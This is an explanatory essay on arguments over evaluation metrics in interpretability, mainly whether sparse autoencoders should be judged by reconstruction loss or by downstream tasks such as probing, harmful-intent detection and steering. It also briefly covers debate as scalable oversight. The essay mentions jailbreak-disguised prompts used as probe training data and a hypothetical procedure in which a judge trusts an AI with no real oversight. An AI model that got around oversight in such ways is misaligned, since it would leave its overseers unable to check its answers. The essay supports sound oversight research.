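# Disputing the evaluation metric as a reply to negative interpretability results

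## What does it mean to say that a method was scored on the wrong metric?

Defenders of a method that does poorly on a test can dispute the evaluation metric, which means replying that the test measured the wrong thing. Two neighbouring fields of AI research are especially open to this reply. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, rather than only its outputs. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways that people or weaker AI systems can supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. Both groups want to know things that nobody can measure directly, such as whether a tool has found the concepts a network really uses. They therefore have to score their methods on something else, which leaves room to argue about the score.

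### Target, task and metric

The *target* is the property researchers want to know about. The *task* is what a method has to do to earn a score, and the *evaluation metric* is the number used to score it, such as its accuracy or the size of its errors. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 tests of language models, illustrates the distinction with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The target is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match the key exactly. A critic might dispute the task, perhaps because the problems need little reasoning, or the metric, perhaps because a correct answer in an odd format is marked wrong. People say "wrong metric" for both complaints, because changing the task also changes the score.

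Exact matching is a *proxy metric*, which researchers use because they cannot measure the target directly. Some proxies come from a *downstream task*, such as spotting harmful requests. Such a task can be described without reference to interpretability, and the method competes with other tools on it. A *baseline* is a simpler or rival method that researchers score on the same task. Without one, a score of 80% means very little, since a much simpler tool might reach 79%. A *null baseline* is a deliberately uninformative version of the method, such as one with random parts, and a sound metric should give it a low score.

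A metric is *valid* for a target if its scores vary with the target. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, sets a stricter standard for tests in general, requiring that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Both conditions matter in interpretability. A score can rise with the target only because both depend on something else, such as network size, and then stop rising with it once researchers optimise the score. And if a network has no definite set of concepts, no metric can be valid for finding them.

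Researchers usually have to check validity indirectly because they cannot observe the target. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the social-science approach, which distinguishes a theoretical quantity from any measurement of it. Different measurements of the same quantity should agree with one another (convergent validity), and their pattern of agreement should distinguish them from measurements of other things (discriminant validity). However, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that several indicators may agree because they share a bias, so researchers also need to explain why the indicators measure the intended property. The same paper requires researchers to demonstrate validity for the particular claim and use at issue, since a metric can be a good measure of how well a tool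 compresses data but a poor measure of whether the tool finds concepts.

### The methods in dispute

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, a vector, which later layers transform. These vectors are the network's *activations*. One can picture an activation vector as a point in a space of very many dimensions, in which some directions correspond to concepts. For example, the further a point lies along the direction for refusal, the more the model tends to refuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, treats this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

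A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. They run the model on labelled inputs, record the activation vector *h* at some layer, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for one label and negative for the other. A *truth probe* is a linear probe trained on statements labelled "true" or "false". A successful probe shows that a property is *decodable*, meaning that a classifier can read it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it.

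A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns *h* into a list of values *z*, usually much longer than *h*, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry belongs to one *latent*, a unit with its own direction and its own pattern of firing. A decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction and adds up the results to get *ĥ*, a reconstruction of *h*. In one common form, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give in *Position*, a paper on what these tools are good for, training minimises

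‖*ĥ* − *h*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the sizes of the latents' values and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly it does so. Researchers then read the texts on which a latent fires and guess what it stands for. They hope each latent stands for one concept, but the formula has terms only for error and sparsity.

In a *causal intervention*, researchers change a model's activations while it runs and measure how its output changes. *Steering* adds a chosen direction *v* to an activation *h* with strength α, giving *h* + α*v*. *Ablating* a probe's direction *w* removes the part of *h* that lies along *w* and leaves the rest unchanged, giving *h* − (*h·w*/‖*w*‖²)*w*. If the model then gets worse at some task, that is evidence that it relied on what the researchers removed. Unchanged performance is weaker evidence that it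 didn't, because the same information may have been available elsewhere in the network, as Barez and colleagues note.

*Debate* is an oversight method and does not use activations. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. Lying should be a poor strategy because an equally capable opponent gains by exposing the lie. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds a simpler baseline in which the judge answers without help from a stronger model. Most experiments report *judge accuracy*, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the right answer. Experiments can also measure the judge's *calibration*, which is how closely the judge's stated confidence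 matches how often the judge is right.

### The form of the reply

Stripped of its subject matter, the reply runs as follows.

- Method M scored badly on metric A.
- A does not track the target T.
- Another metric, B, does track T.
- M does well on B.
- So the bad score on A does not refute M.

Everyone usually accepts the opening line. The three in the middle can each fail.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make the complaint against A bluntly in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They call judge accuracy "the wrong metric" for evaluating oversight methods from the standpoint of alignment. As a counterexample, they imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly pick the true answer, so the judge would score very well even though nobody would be overseeing anything. They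 propose instead to measure how much more an AI gains with the judge by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They wanted a way to compare oversight methods in general and weren't explaining away a particular bad score, but a defender of debate could use both their objection to judge accuracy and their proposed replacement.

A defender who claims that A does not track T has to show that the fault in A is large enough, and of the right kind, to explain this particular bad score. All proxies are imperfect, and an imperfect proxy still provides evidence. Suppose that methods which really do find a network's concepts score badly on A 40% of the time, while methods which do not find them score badly 80% of the time. A would be a mediocre metric, but a bad score on it would still double the odds against the method. Someone who thought the method had a one in two chance of working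 should lower that to one in three. The score would be worthless only if the two rates were equal. Showing that A has some fault is also not enough because such faults are easy to find. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% offered any evidence that their test measured what it was meant to measure.

If the defender does show that, they can conclude without B that M is untested, but this only puts M back where it stood before the experiment. To conclude that M works, the defender also needs the two claims about B, and discussions of negative results can go from "the test was no good" to "the method is fine" without supplying them.

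The claim that B tracks T needs its own evidence, because B is usually a proxy too. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper about causal claims in interpretability, use "metric sufficiency" for the assumption that the measured behaviour reflects the causal property of interest. They list it among the things researchers take for granted when they swap activations between runs of a model. In ten interpretability papers they found no section that set out such assumptions, and five of the ten treated a good score on a validation metric as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to hold. Lin and Liu picked the ten by hand, so the count doesn't estimate how common the practice is. Anyone who abandons accuracy for causal intervention as the better metric also relies on metric sufficiency, and so has to argue that the intervention's result reflects the target.

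Whether M does well on B is an empirical question, and "well" has to mean better than some baseline. In debate, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because their consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and they would have been more impressed if debate had clearly beaten the judge working alone.

### Replies that resemble it

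Defenders of a method have other answers to a bad result, and in conversation people mix these up with the complaint about the metric. One is that the metric was right but the experimenters applied it badly. Kenton and colleagues raise both doubts about their own study. They measured judge accuracy as a proxy for how useful debate would be in training AI systems, but they caution that they trained no debaters, which is a doubt about the metric. They also suspect that their judge models had plenty of practice at answering questions and little at weighing debates, which is a doubt about the execution. The second doubt is no reason to replace judge accuracy as the metric. The remedy is to train better judges and measure their accuracy again.

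Another answer is that the method is good for a different task. Peng and colleagues make this case for sparse autoencoders. They accept that simpler tools do better when the researcher can name the concept beforehand and wants to detect it or steer with it. They recommend sparse autoencoders when the concept is unknown, as when someone asks what makes readers click on certain headlines. This argument changes the task, so the original score is still evidence of how well the method does the original one.

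Whether a critic is changing the target or disputing the metric depends on what people originally had in mind. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts as a check on whether sparse autoencoders were a worthwhile technique at all. A critic who replies that detection was never a fair sign of their worth is disputing the metric, whereas replying that they have other merits concedes the result on detection.

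Another reply is to promise that a later version of the method will succeed. This forecast assumes that A is a reasonable metric, since otherwise no later score on A could confirm it. Peng and colleagues also allow for this possibility, remarking that new techniques may make sparse autoencoders more competitive at detection and steering. Progress on a different metric would not be enough to fulfill the promise. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which itself reports a negative result, warns that although newer designs improve reconstruction error, it may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about.

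### When two methods trade places

A small invented example shows that a change in ranking settles little. In it, a network's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 3 for a long text and −3 for a short one. The second is 1 for a threatening text and −1 for a harmless one. All four combinations are equally common. Method P keeps the first number and replaces the second with its average, 0. Method Q keeps the second and replaces the first with 0. One metric is the squared reconstruction error. The other is the share of texts that a classifier can correctly sort into threatening and harmless from the method's output alone.

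| Method | Squared error per text (lower is better) | Texts sorted correctly (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| P, keeps length | 1 | 50% |
| Q, keeps threat | 9 | 100% |

P is much better than Q at reconstruction but much worse at sorting, where it does no better than chance. A defender of Q who has just seen the reconstruction errors will call reconstruction the wrong metric and sorting the right one. A defender of P who has just seen the sorting scores can argue the opposite, and nothing in the table favours either defender.

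Whether a metric is valid depends on the question it is used to answer. If a company wants a filter for threatening messages, the sorting score measures almost exactly what it needs, and Q is the better method. If a researcher instead wants to know what the network uses to write its replies, and the network uses length and ignores threat, then P is better because it kept length. Q recovered information that can be decoded but that the network doesn't use. Reconstruction error also ranks P first, but only by luck. If the network had used threat and ignored length, the errors would still have been 1 and 9, and the sorting scores would have been the same too. Neither metric varies with what the network uses, so neither is valid for the researcher's question, and showing that one is bad is not evidence for the other. To answer the question, the researcher would have to intervene by setting each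 number to zero in turn and checking whether the replies change.

Such reversals also occur in real experiments. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares an ordinary network with two versions constrained to be more interpretable. The ordinary network ranked first on mean absolute error, the average gap between its predictions and scores that people had assigned, but last on a measure of whether its predictions kept the order those scores imply. The paper concludes that mean absolute error is an unsuitable proxy for interpretability. That may well be right, but the conclusion depends on the paper's prior theory that an interpretable model has to preserve orderings of this kind. A reader who rejected the theory could accept all the results without concluding anything about which metric to trust.

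## Why did researchers stop judging sparse autoencoders by reconstruction loss?

Critics of sparse autoencoders were the first to change the metric in this dispute. Up to 2024, researchers compared designs mainly by how accurately they could rebuild a network's activations from a few latents, and newer designs kept improving by that measure. In early 2025, three groups instead tested sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks, where simpler methods performed better.

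### The objective and the trade-off curve

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, of the AI company Anthropic, set the pattern for training sparse autoencoders on language models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The encoder and decoder compute

*z* = ReLU(*W*(*h* − *b*) + *c*) and *ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each column of the matrix *D* is one latent's direction. Over a large sample of activations, training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty λ‖*z*‖₁.

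Researchers want few latents to fire on each input, but training works by small adjustments, and the number that fire, called L0, doesn't change smoothly. They therefore penalise the sum of the latents' values instead. A network could lower this penalty without changing its reconstructions by halving every value and doubling the length of every direction, so researchers fix the lengths at one. The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that ought to fire, which makes the reconstructions too small. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their version keeps the *k* largest values, sets the rest to zero and trains on the squared error alone.

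A raw squared error means little, because some networks have larger activations than others. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a method that always guesses the average activation, *h̄*. One minus that ratio is the *explained variance*:

1 − Σ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ‖*h* − *h̄*‖².

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average. In the invented network with one number for a text's length and another for its threat, length has a variance of 9 and threat has a variance of 1, for a total of 10. Method P, which keeps length and deletes threat, has an error of 1 and so explains 90% of the variance. The score measures how much of the activation a method keeps but does not show which part it deletes.

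Researchers also measure how well the language model works when it runs on the reconstructions. If *H* is the model's normal loss at predicting the next word, *H\** its loss with reconstructions in place of the activations, and *H*₀ its loss with zeros in their place, then the *loss recovered* is (*H\** − *H*₀)/(*H* − *H*₀). This is closer than reconstruction loss to what the network does with its activations, but replacing activations with zeros damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest sparse autoencoder, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on OpenAI's GPT-4. Yet when GPT-4 ran on that autoencoder's reconstructions, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

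Letting more latents fire improves fidelity, so a single fidelity score can't show which of two designs is better. Researchers instead train a series of sparse autoencoders of each design with different values of λ and plot fidelity against L0. A design is better if its curve shows higher fidelity at every level of sparsity. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method to argue for a new design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their gated version needed about half as many firing latents as the standard one for comparable fidelity.

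### A stand-in for features nobody can list

Researchers settled for this curve because nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses. With such a list, they could check how many of those features a sparse autoencoder had found. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* avoids the problem by using models trained on records of chess and Othello games, where, unlike in ordinary text, some features are obvious candidates, such as whether there is a knight on F3. Reconstruction error needs no labels, takes little compute, and is what training already minimises. It is also somewhat relevant, since a dictionary that loses most of an activation can hardly be a full account of it.

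Researchers building sparse autoencoders knew the limits of this score well before the negative results. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warned that an autoencoder could score well and still be useless for interpretability, and that the field had not agreed on how to test usefulness. They had raters judge 150 latents from one language model and 192 from another, mostly without knowing which autoencoder design each came from. On a scale from 0 (no clear meaning) to 2 (clear meaning), gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than baseline latents, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The gated design therefore greatly improved the trade-off curve but made latents only slightly more interpretable, or possibly no more interpretable at all.

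Gao and colleagues pointed out that the curve stops being informative at its extreme. A sparse autoencoder with infinitely many latents, only one of which fires at a time, could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct them all perfectly, with the best possible sparsity, but reveal no structure. They proposed several other measures, including one that looks much like the tests of 2025. For this one, they collected 61 classification datasets and checked whether a single latent could do the classifying for each. The sparse autoencoders did well, but against a weak baseline that used single entries of the activation vector, whereas a linear probe would have combined all of them.

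*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) later showed that reconstruction error can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the right one, even in an ordinary-sized sparse autoencoder. For example, suppose a network represents "France" and "Paris" as two perpendicular directions of length one, half of all texts mention only France, and the other half mention both. Suppose also that the sparse autoencoder can fire only one latent per text. If its latents are "France" and "Paris", it misses one concept in every text that mentions both, for an average squared error of 0.5. If it replaces the "Paris" latent with a blend of Paris and France, its error falls to zero, but it no longer has a latent for Paris.

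Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 present on average, and allowed only five latents to fire. A sparse autoencoder with the correct features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while one that had learned blends of features had 2.73, so anyone choosing by the trade-off curve between sparsity and reconstruction would have rejected the correct one. The problem arises when L0, the number of latents that fire, is set too low. With an L0 of 11, training recovered the true features. But nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think it is set too low in most sparse autoencoders in use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports a related problem, which is that image models with random weights give reconstruction scores comparable to those of trained models.

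Researchers still measure reconstruction, but they no longer treat a good trade-off curve between reconstruction and sparsity as enough to show that a sparse autoencoder is good. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, treats a good curve as necessary but not sufficient. *AdaptiveK* (2025) still uses such curves to present a new design.

### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) used probing as its downstream task. People already use probes to look for things such as deceptive behaviour, so better probes would be useful. There was also reason to expect sparse autoencoders to improve them. A linear probe on raw activations combines thousands of numbers and can easily overfit to accidental patterns in its training data. If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should overfit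 less.

They assembled 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each text, they recorded the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B model at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and passed them through a ready-made sparse autoencoder. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples and trained a classifier on those. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods trained on the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression (a linear probe) to small neural networks.

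The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't just ask which method had the higher AUC, however. They imagined a practitioner with a quiver of methods who tries them all on validation data, picks the best and then uses it on new data. The benefit of sparse autoencoders is then

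AUC(best of baselines and SAE probes) − AUC(best of baselines),

where "best" means best on the validation data and the AUCs come from separate test data. This "quiver of arrows" design prevents a flattering mistake. With enough sparse autoencoders to choose from, one of them will beat the baselines on the test data by luck, but the practitioner can't know in advance which one. It also has a cost for sparse autoencoders, because adding several probes gives more chances to pick one that merely got lucky on the validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that sparse autoencoders also lost in direct comparisons.

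With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked a sparse autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have dropped slightly. That was no surprise, as an ordinary probe has little trouble in such conditions. The real test was in four harder regimes:

- **Scarce data.** The number of training examples ranged from 1,024 down to 2.
- **Class imbalance.** Positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
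- **Label noise.** The experimenters flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Covariate shift.** On eight datasets the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for instance because they were in another language.

The quiver needs validation data that resemble the test data. The last two regimes don't provide such data, so for those Kantamneni and colleagues compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. Sparse autoencoders brought no overall improvement in any of the four regimes. They did worst under covariate shift, and one example shows why. A latent that seemed to represent the concept of a living room was closer to a detector for the English phrase. It identified "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French texts was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French translation at all.

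Researchers at Anthropic, however, had earlier found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder probes on a single dataset about biological weapons. They had taken each latent's highest value across all tokens of the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. On last tokens, sparse autoencoder probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, the win rate rose to 19.6%.

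The sparse autoencoder probe now used the whole text, while the baseline used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a baseline that also uses every token and learns how much weight to give each. They then used validation data to choose between the whole-text and last-token versions of each method, and the sparse autoencoder win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had depended on limiting the baseline to the last token. The new rate is still higher than 2.2%, so using the whole text may have helped sparse autoencoders somewhat more than it helped the baselines.

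Kantamneni and colleagues found latents more useful for inspecting the data. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent fired on ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical, such as "He will can go". A vote among three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. The researchers also found this kind of mistake by checking sentences where an ordinary probe's output differed from the label, though the latent was clearly more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

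They also compared eight sparse autoencoder designs by using each for probing on a smaller Gemma model. The designs were published between October 2023 and December 2024, a period in which the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity improved considerably. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. If reconstruction at a given sparsity were a good proxy for usefulness in probing, more than a year of progress on it should have produced a clearer improvement.

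### The favourable post that came first

The paper reversed an earlier conclusion by its two lead authors. Their post "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", signed Subhash and Josh, reported tests on just over 60 datasets. Sparse autoencoder probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time across different amounts of training data, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of labels flipped, the probes won on more than 40% of datasets, and with more noise they won on over 60%. The post recommended the probes as a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but a note now at the top withdraws that recommendation.

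Part of the reversal came from a change in scoring. A method that wins 35% of the time can still make a practitioner worse off if it loses badly on the other datasets or if nobody can predict where it will win. The post had already reported that sparse autoencoders had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there were few examples. The quiver design combines wins and losses by measuring the average gain from having sparse autoencoders available, which was about zero. The paper also used more datasets and a different selection of sparse autoencoders, so the change in scoring can't explain the whole reversal.

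In this case researchers changed the metric after a good result, and the change made the method they had hoped to recommend look worse. This somewhat weakens the suspicion that they picked the metric to get the answer they wanted. Their reason for the change would also have held after a bad result, since practitioners can't choose a method by looking at the test data.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

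Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. In an early progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do basic research on them. By March 2025 it had tested whether they could help spot users with harmful intentions.

Smith and colleagues wanted a task that they could score objectively, that other people cared about, and on which sparse autoencoders might have an advantage. They expected an ordinary linear probe to do at least as well on prompts like those in its training data. They expected the advantage to appear on unfamiliar prompts, where a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on superficial patterns.

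For training, the researchers mixed harmful requests with harmless ones and disguised some with "jailbreaks", text meant to trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. They also wrapped harmful text in innocent tasks, such as counting its words, so that some alarming-looking prompts were harmless. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from different collections and used jailbreaks and wrappers that had not appeared in training.

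Smith and colleagues' dense probe, a linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

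Smith and colleagues then tested whether the training data explained the sparse autoencoders' poor performance. The data had included no replies from a chat model, and harmful intent appears largely in chat. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new ones from scratch on chat data worked about as well.

They also trained a linear probe on the reconstructions, with all the latents available. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUC was only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra chat training. So the reconstruction itself was missing some of the information that mattered, and restricting the probe to a few latents can't have been the whole problem. A reconstruction score couldn't have revealed this, because a method can score well and still lose the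 relevant information, as method P could by explaining 90% of the variance while deleting all information about threat.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They say their probing results alone would not have been enough for this decision. They also relied on negative results from other groups, including work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and on the shortage of convincing successes. They kept sparse autoencoders as a tool for exploration, having used them to discover that only the harmless half of their training data contained questions. They removed this difference before the comparison, which probably helped the dense probe too. They recommend that researchers who stay in the field spend much less effort on improving the trade-off curve and more on finding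 out what limits sparse autoencoders in practice.

### AxBench: detecting and steering

Probing only tests whether a concept can be read from activations. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also tested steering, which aims to make a model write about a concept. They wanted a common test for methods of controlling language models because earlier comparisons had covered few methods on small problems.

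They used 500 concepts for each of four settings (two layers in each of two Gemma models), taken from the labels that an automatic system had given to latents of existing sparse autoencoders. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the detection test also included decoys that used a related word in a different sense. The scores are again AUCs.

To test steering, Wu and colleagues had the altered model answer ordinary instructions. Another language model then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it worked in the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores zero. For each method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and scored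 the best one on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

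Difference in means is one of the simplest methods. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat sparse autoencoders at both tasks. Prompting, which for steering means adding a written instruction, also beat them at both. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both tasks from labelled examples. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

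The two sparse autoencoder rows differ only in how Wu and colleagues chose the latent. Detection was poor when they relied on the automatic label, but the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when they used labelled examples to find the latent that best separated the classes. Much of the failure at detection therefore came from bad labels, and the dictionary often contained a suitable latent. Even the better score isn't very impressive, since counting words gets 0.914 without looking inside the model.

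Choosing latents this way did not improve the steering score, which fell from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe was almost the best method at detection but worse than sparse autoencoders at steering. A direction that detects a concept may not produce it, so researchers get different rankings from different downstream tasks even when they no longer judge by reconstruction loss.

Wu and colleagues accept that the sparse autoencoders did poorly at least partly because of poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since reported steering scores close to LoRA's after using a supervised procedure to choose and label latents.

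### Had the critics settled on the test beforehand?

Critics who reject a metric on which a method does well must show that it fails to measure what matters and that their replacement does better, just as defenders must when they reject a metric on which the method does badly. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that reconstruction loss is easy to optimise and that lowering it need not mean understanding a network better. They argue that a real advance in understanding should help with some practical task on which success is hard to fake. Smith and colleagues add that this holds even if networks have no definite set of true concepts, because an imperfect tool can still be useful.

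The case against the old metric was strong and didn't depend on the new results. In June 2024, before any of the three tests came out, Gao and colleagues had described how a sparse autoencoder could score perfectly on the metric and still be useless. Seven of the eight people who developed the gated design, which became known for its results on the trade-off curve, also signed the Google DeepMind post, so the critics weren't outsiders promoting a rival theory.

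The case for the new metrics is weaker. Kantamneni and colleagues call probing a better measure than reconstruction but "still a proxy metric", and they acknowledge that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. If so, a sparse autoencoder could find features and still show no gain on their tests.

None of the three groups appears to have registered its predictions in advance, but the public record supports some of them better than others. Subhash and Josh's post named all four hard regimes and explained why sparse autoencoders might do well in them when the results still looked good, so the regimes can't have been chosen because sparse autoencoders failed there. The quiver score and the stronger whole-text baseline came later. There were good reasons for both, but a sceptic could fairly object that the researchers kept looking for better baselines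 until the advantage had shrunk, and didn't spend as long looking for better ways to use latents.

For the harmful-intent study, we have only the team's own account, written afterwards. It is believable, since people rarely look for a task that will embarrass their own research programme, and the extra chat training gave sparse autoencoders a second chance. *AxBench* does not argue that sparse autoencoders *ought* to beat prompting or methods trained on labelled examples, although Wu and colleagues drew the concepts from sparse autoencoders' own labels, which might seem to favour sparse autoencoders. Its scores show which method to use for a concept one can already name, but by themselves they are much weaker evidence of whether the latents match anything in the model.

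Smith and colleagues doubted their own prediction after seeing the results. They had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, each with its own latent or small group of latents. If the model has no such compact representation, even a perfect sparse autoencoder would do badly with 20 latents, while a dense probe could combine weak signals from many concepts. Their experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which the concepts exist but the sparse autoencoder failed to learn them. In either case, they counted the result against sparse autoencoders as a practical tool.

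## Were the downstream tasks a fair test of sparse autoencoders?

If a sparse autoencoder with exactly the right concepts could still lose to a linear probe, losing to one is weak evidence that it has the wrong concepts. Smith and colleagues raised this doubt about their own study of harmful intent, and defenders of sparse autoencoders have extended it. Some dispute the downstream tasks, while others accept the tasks and the scores but blame how the experimenters chose latents.

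### Would a perfect dictionary have passed?

Demian Till made the argument in a comment under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the post that summarised the tests on 113 datasets. Till imagined an ideal sparse autoencoder for one layer of a model. It has found every feature that the model represents there, each latent points exactly along its feature, every latent has a clear meaning, and the reconstruction error is zero. With one of these for each part of a model, researchers could work out how the model computes its answers. Till nevertheless doubted that it would do well on the 113 datasets, for these reasons:

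- The model may represent a concept linearly at some other layer but not at the one tested.
- It may not represent the concept linearly anywhere. One dataset asks whether the second half of a prompt follows logically from the first half, and a model may not work this out unless someone asks it to.
- The concept may be a combination of many features, while the sparse autoencoder probes could use only 16 or 128 latents.

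In all these cases a baseline can still do fairly well by combining many features that are each weakly related to the answer.

The limit on latents matters because a linear probe's score can depend on all of them. With zero error, *h* = *Dz* + *b*, so the score *w·h* is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of the latents' values, in which a latent with direction *d* has weight *w·d*. A probe that could use every latent could therefore copy any linear probe exactly, but a probe with 16 latents can come close only if the others contribute little to the score. If a concept were the sum of 200 independent and equally important features, 16 latents would account for just 8% of the variance.

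One commenter in the thread conceded that the results are "not very important" to someone who only ever wanted sparse autoencoders for discovering features without labels. But the commenter had hoped that they would be more broadly useful, and saw the results as evidence against this. The commenter added that sparse autoencoders might faithfully capture the model's own concepts and not the ones people care about, but that this would make them much less useful in practice. Till agreed that anyone planning to use them for probing with scarce data should think again.

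Till also thought it unfair to use the same layer for every dataset, especially one on which the baselines did best on average. He proposed a larger set of candidate probes, covering every method at each of several layers. The reply accepted that the single layer somewhat favoured ordinary probes but expressed doubt that it made a big difference. Neither side offered a measurement. This complaint is about how the test was run, and rerunning the comparison at several layers would settle it.

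Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar objection to Google DeepMind's harmful-intent study. He expected that even with a complete and perfect decomposition, a probe on a few latents might generalise no better than a dense one. In his view, the study had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, he thought, that is disappointing for interpretability in general, and it is a mistake to blame sparse autoencoders in particular. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a clear gap implied a failure to find the right concepts. That failure need not mean the sparse autoencoder was flawed, because harmful intent may not be one of the model's own concepts.

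The objection doesn't account for the drop in performance that Smith and colleagues found when they gave a linear probe the full reconstructions instead of the original activations. An ideal sparse autoencoder would reconstruct the activations exactly, so the probe would have performed equally well on both.

Nobody can build the ideal dictionary for a real language model, though researchers can test one on artificial activations whose features they chose. In the discussion with Marks, another commenter proposed a different remedy: having the probes predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. The model might track something that is not quite people's idea of harmful intent but has a correlation of, say, 0.98 with it. A latent for that would correctly describe the model but still get some of people's labels wrong.

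### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues generalize the point about discovery, recommending sparse autoencoders for unknown concepts. Researchers supply the concept in detection and steering, whereas discovery produces it as an output. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it would answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may not know that surprise predicts how many people click on a headline.

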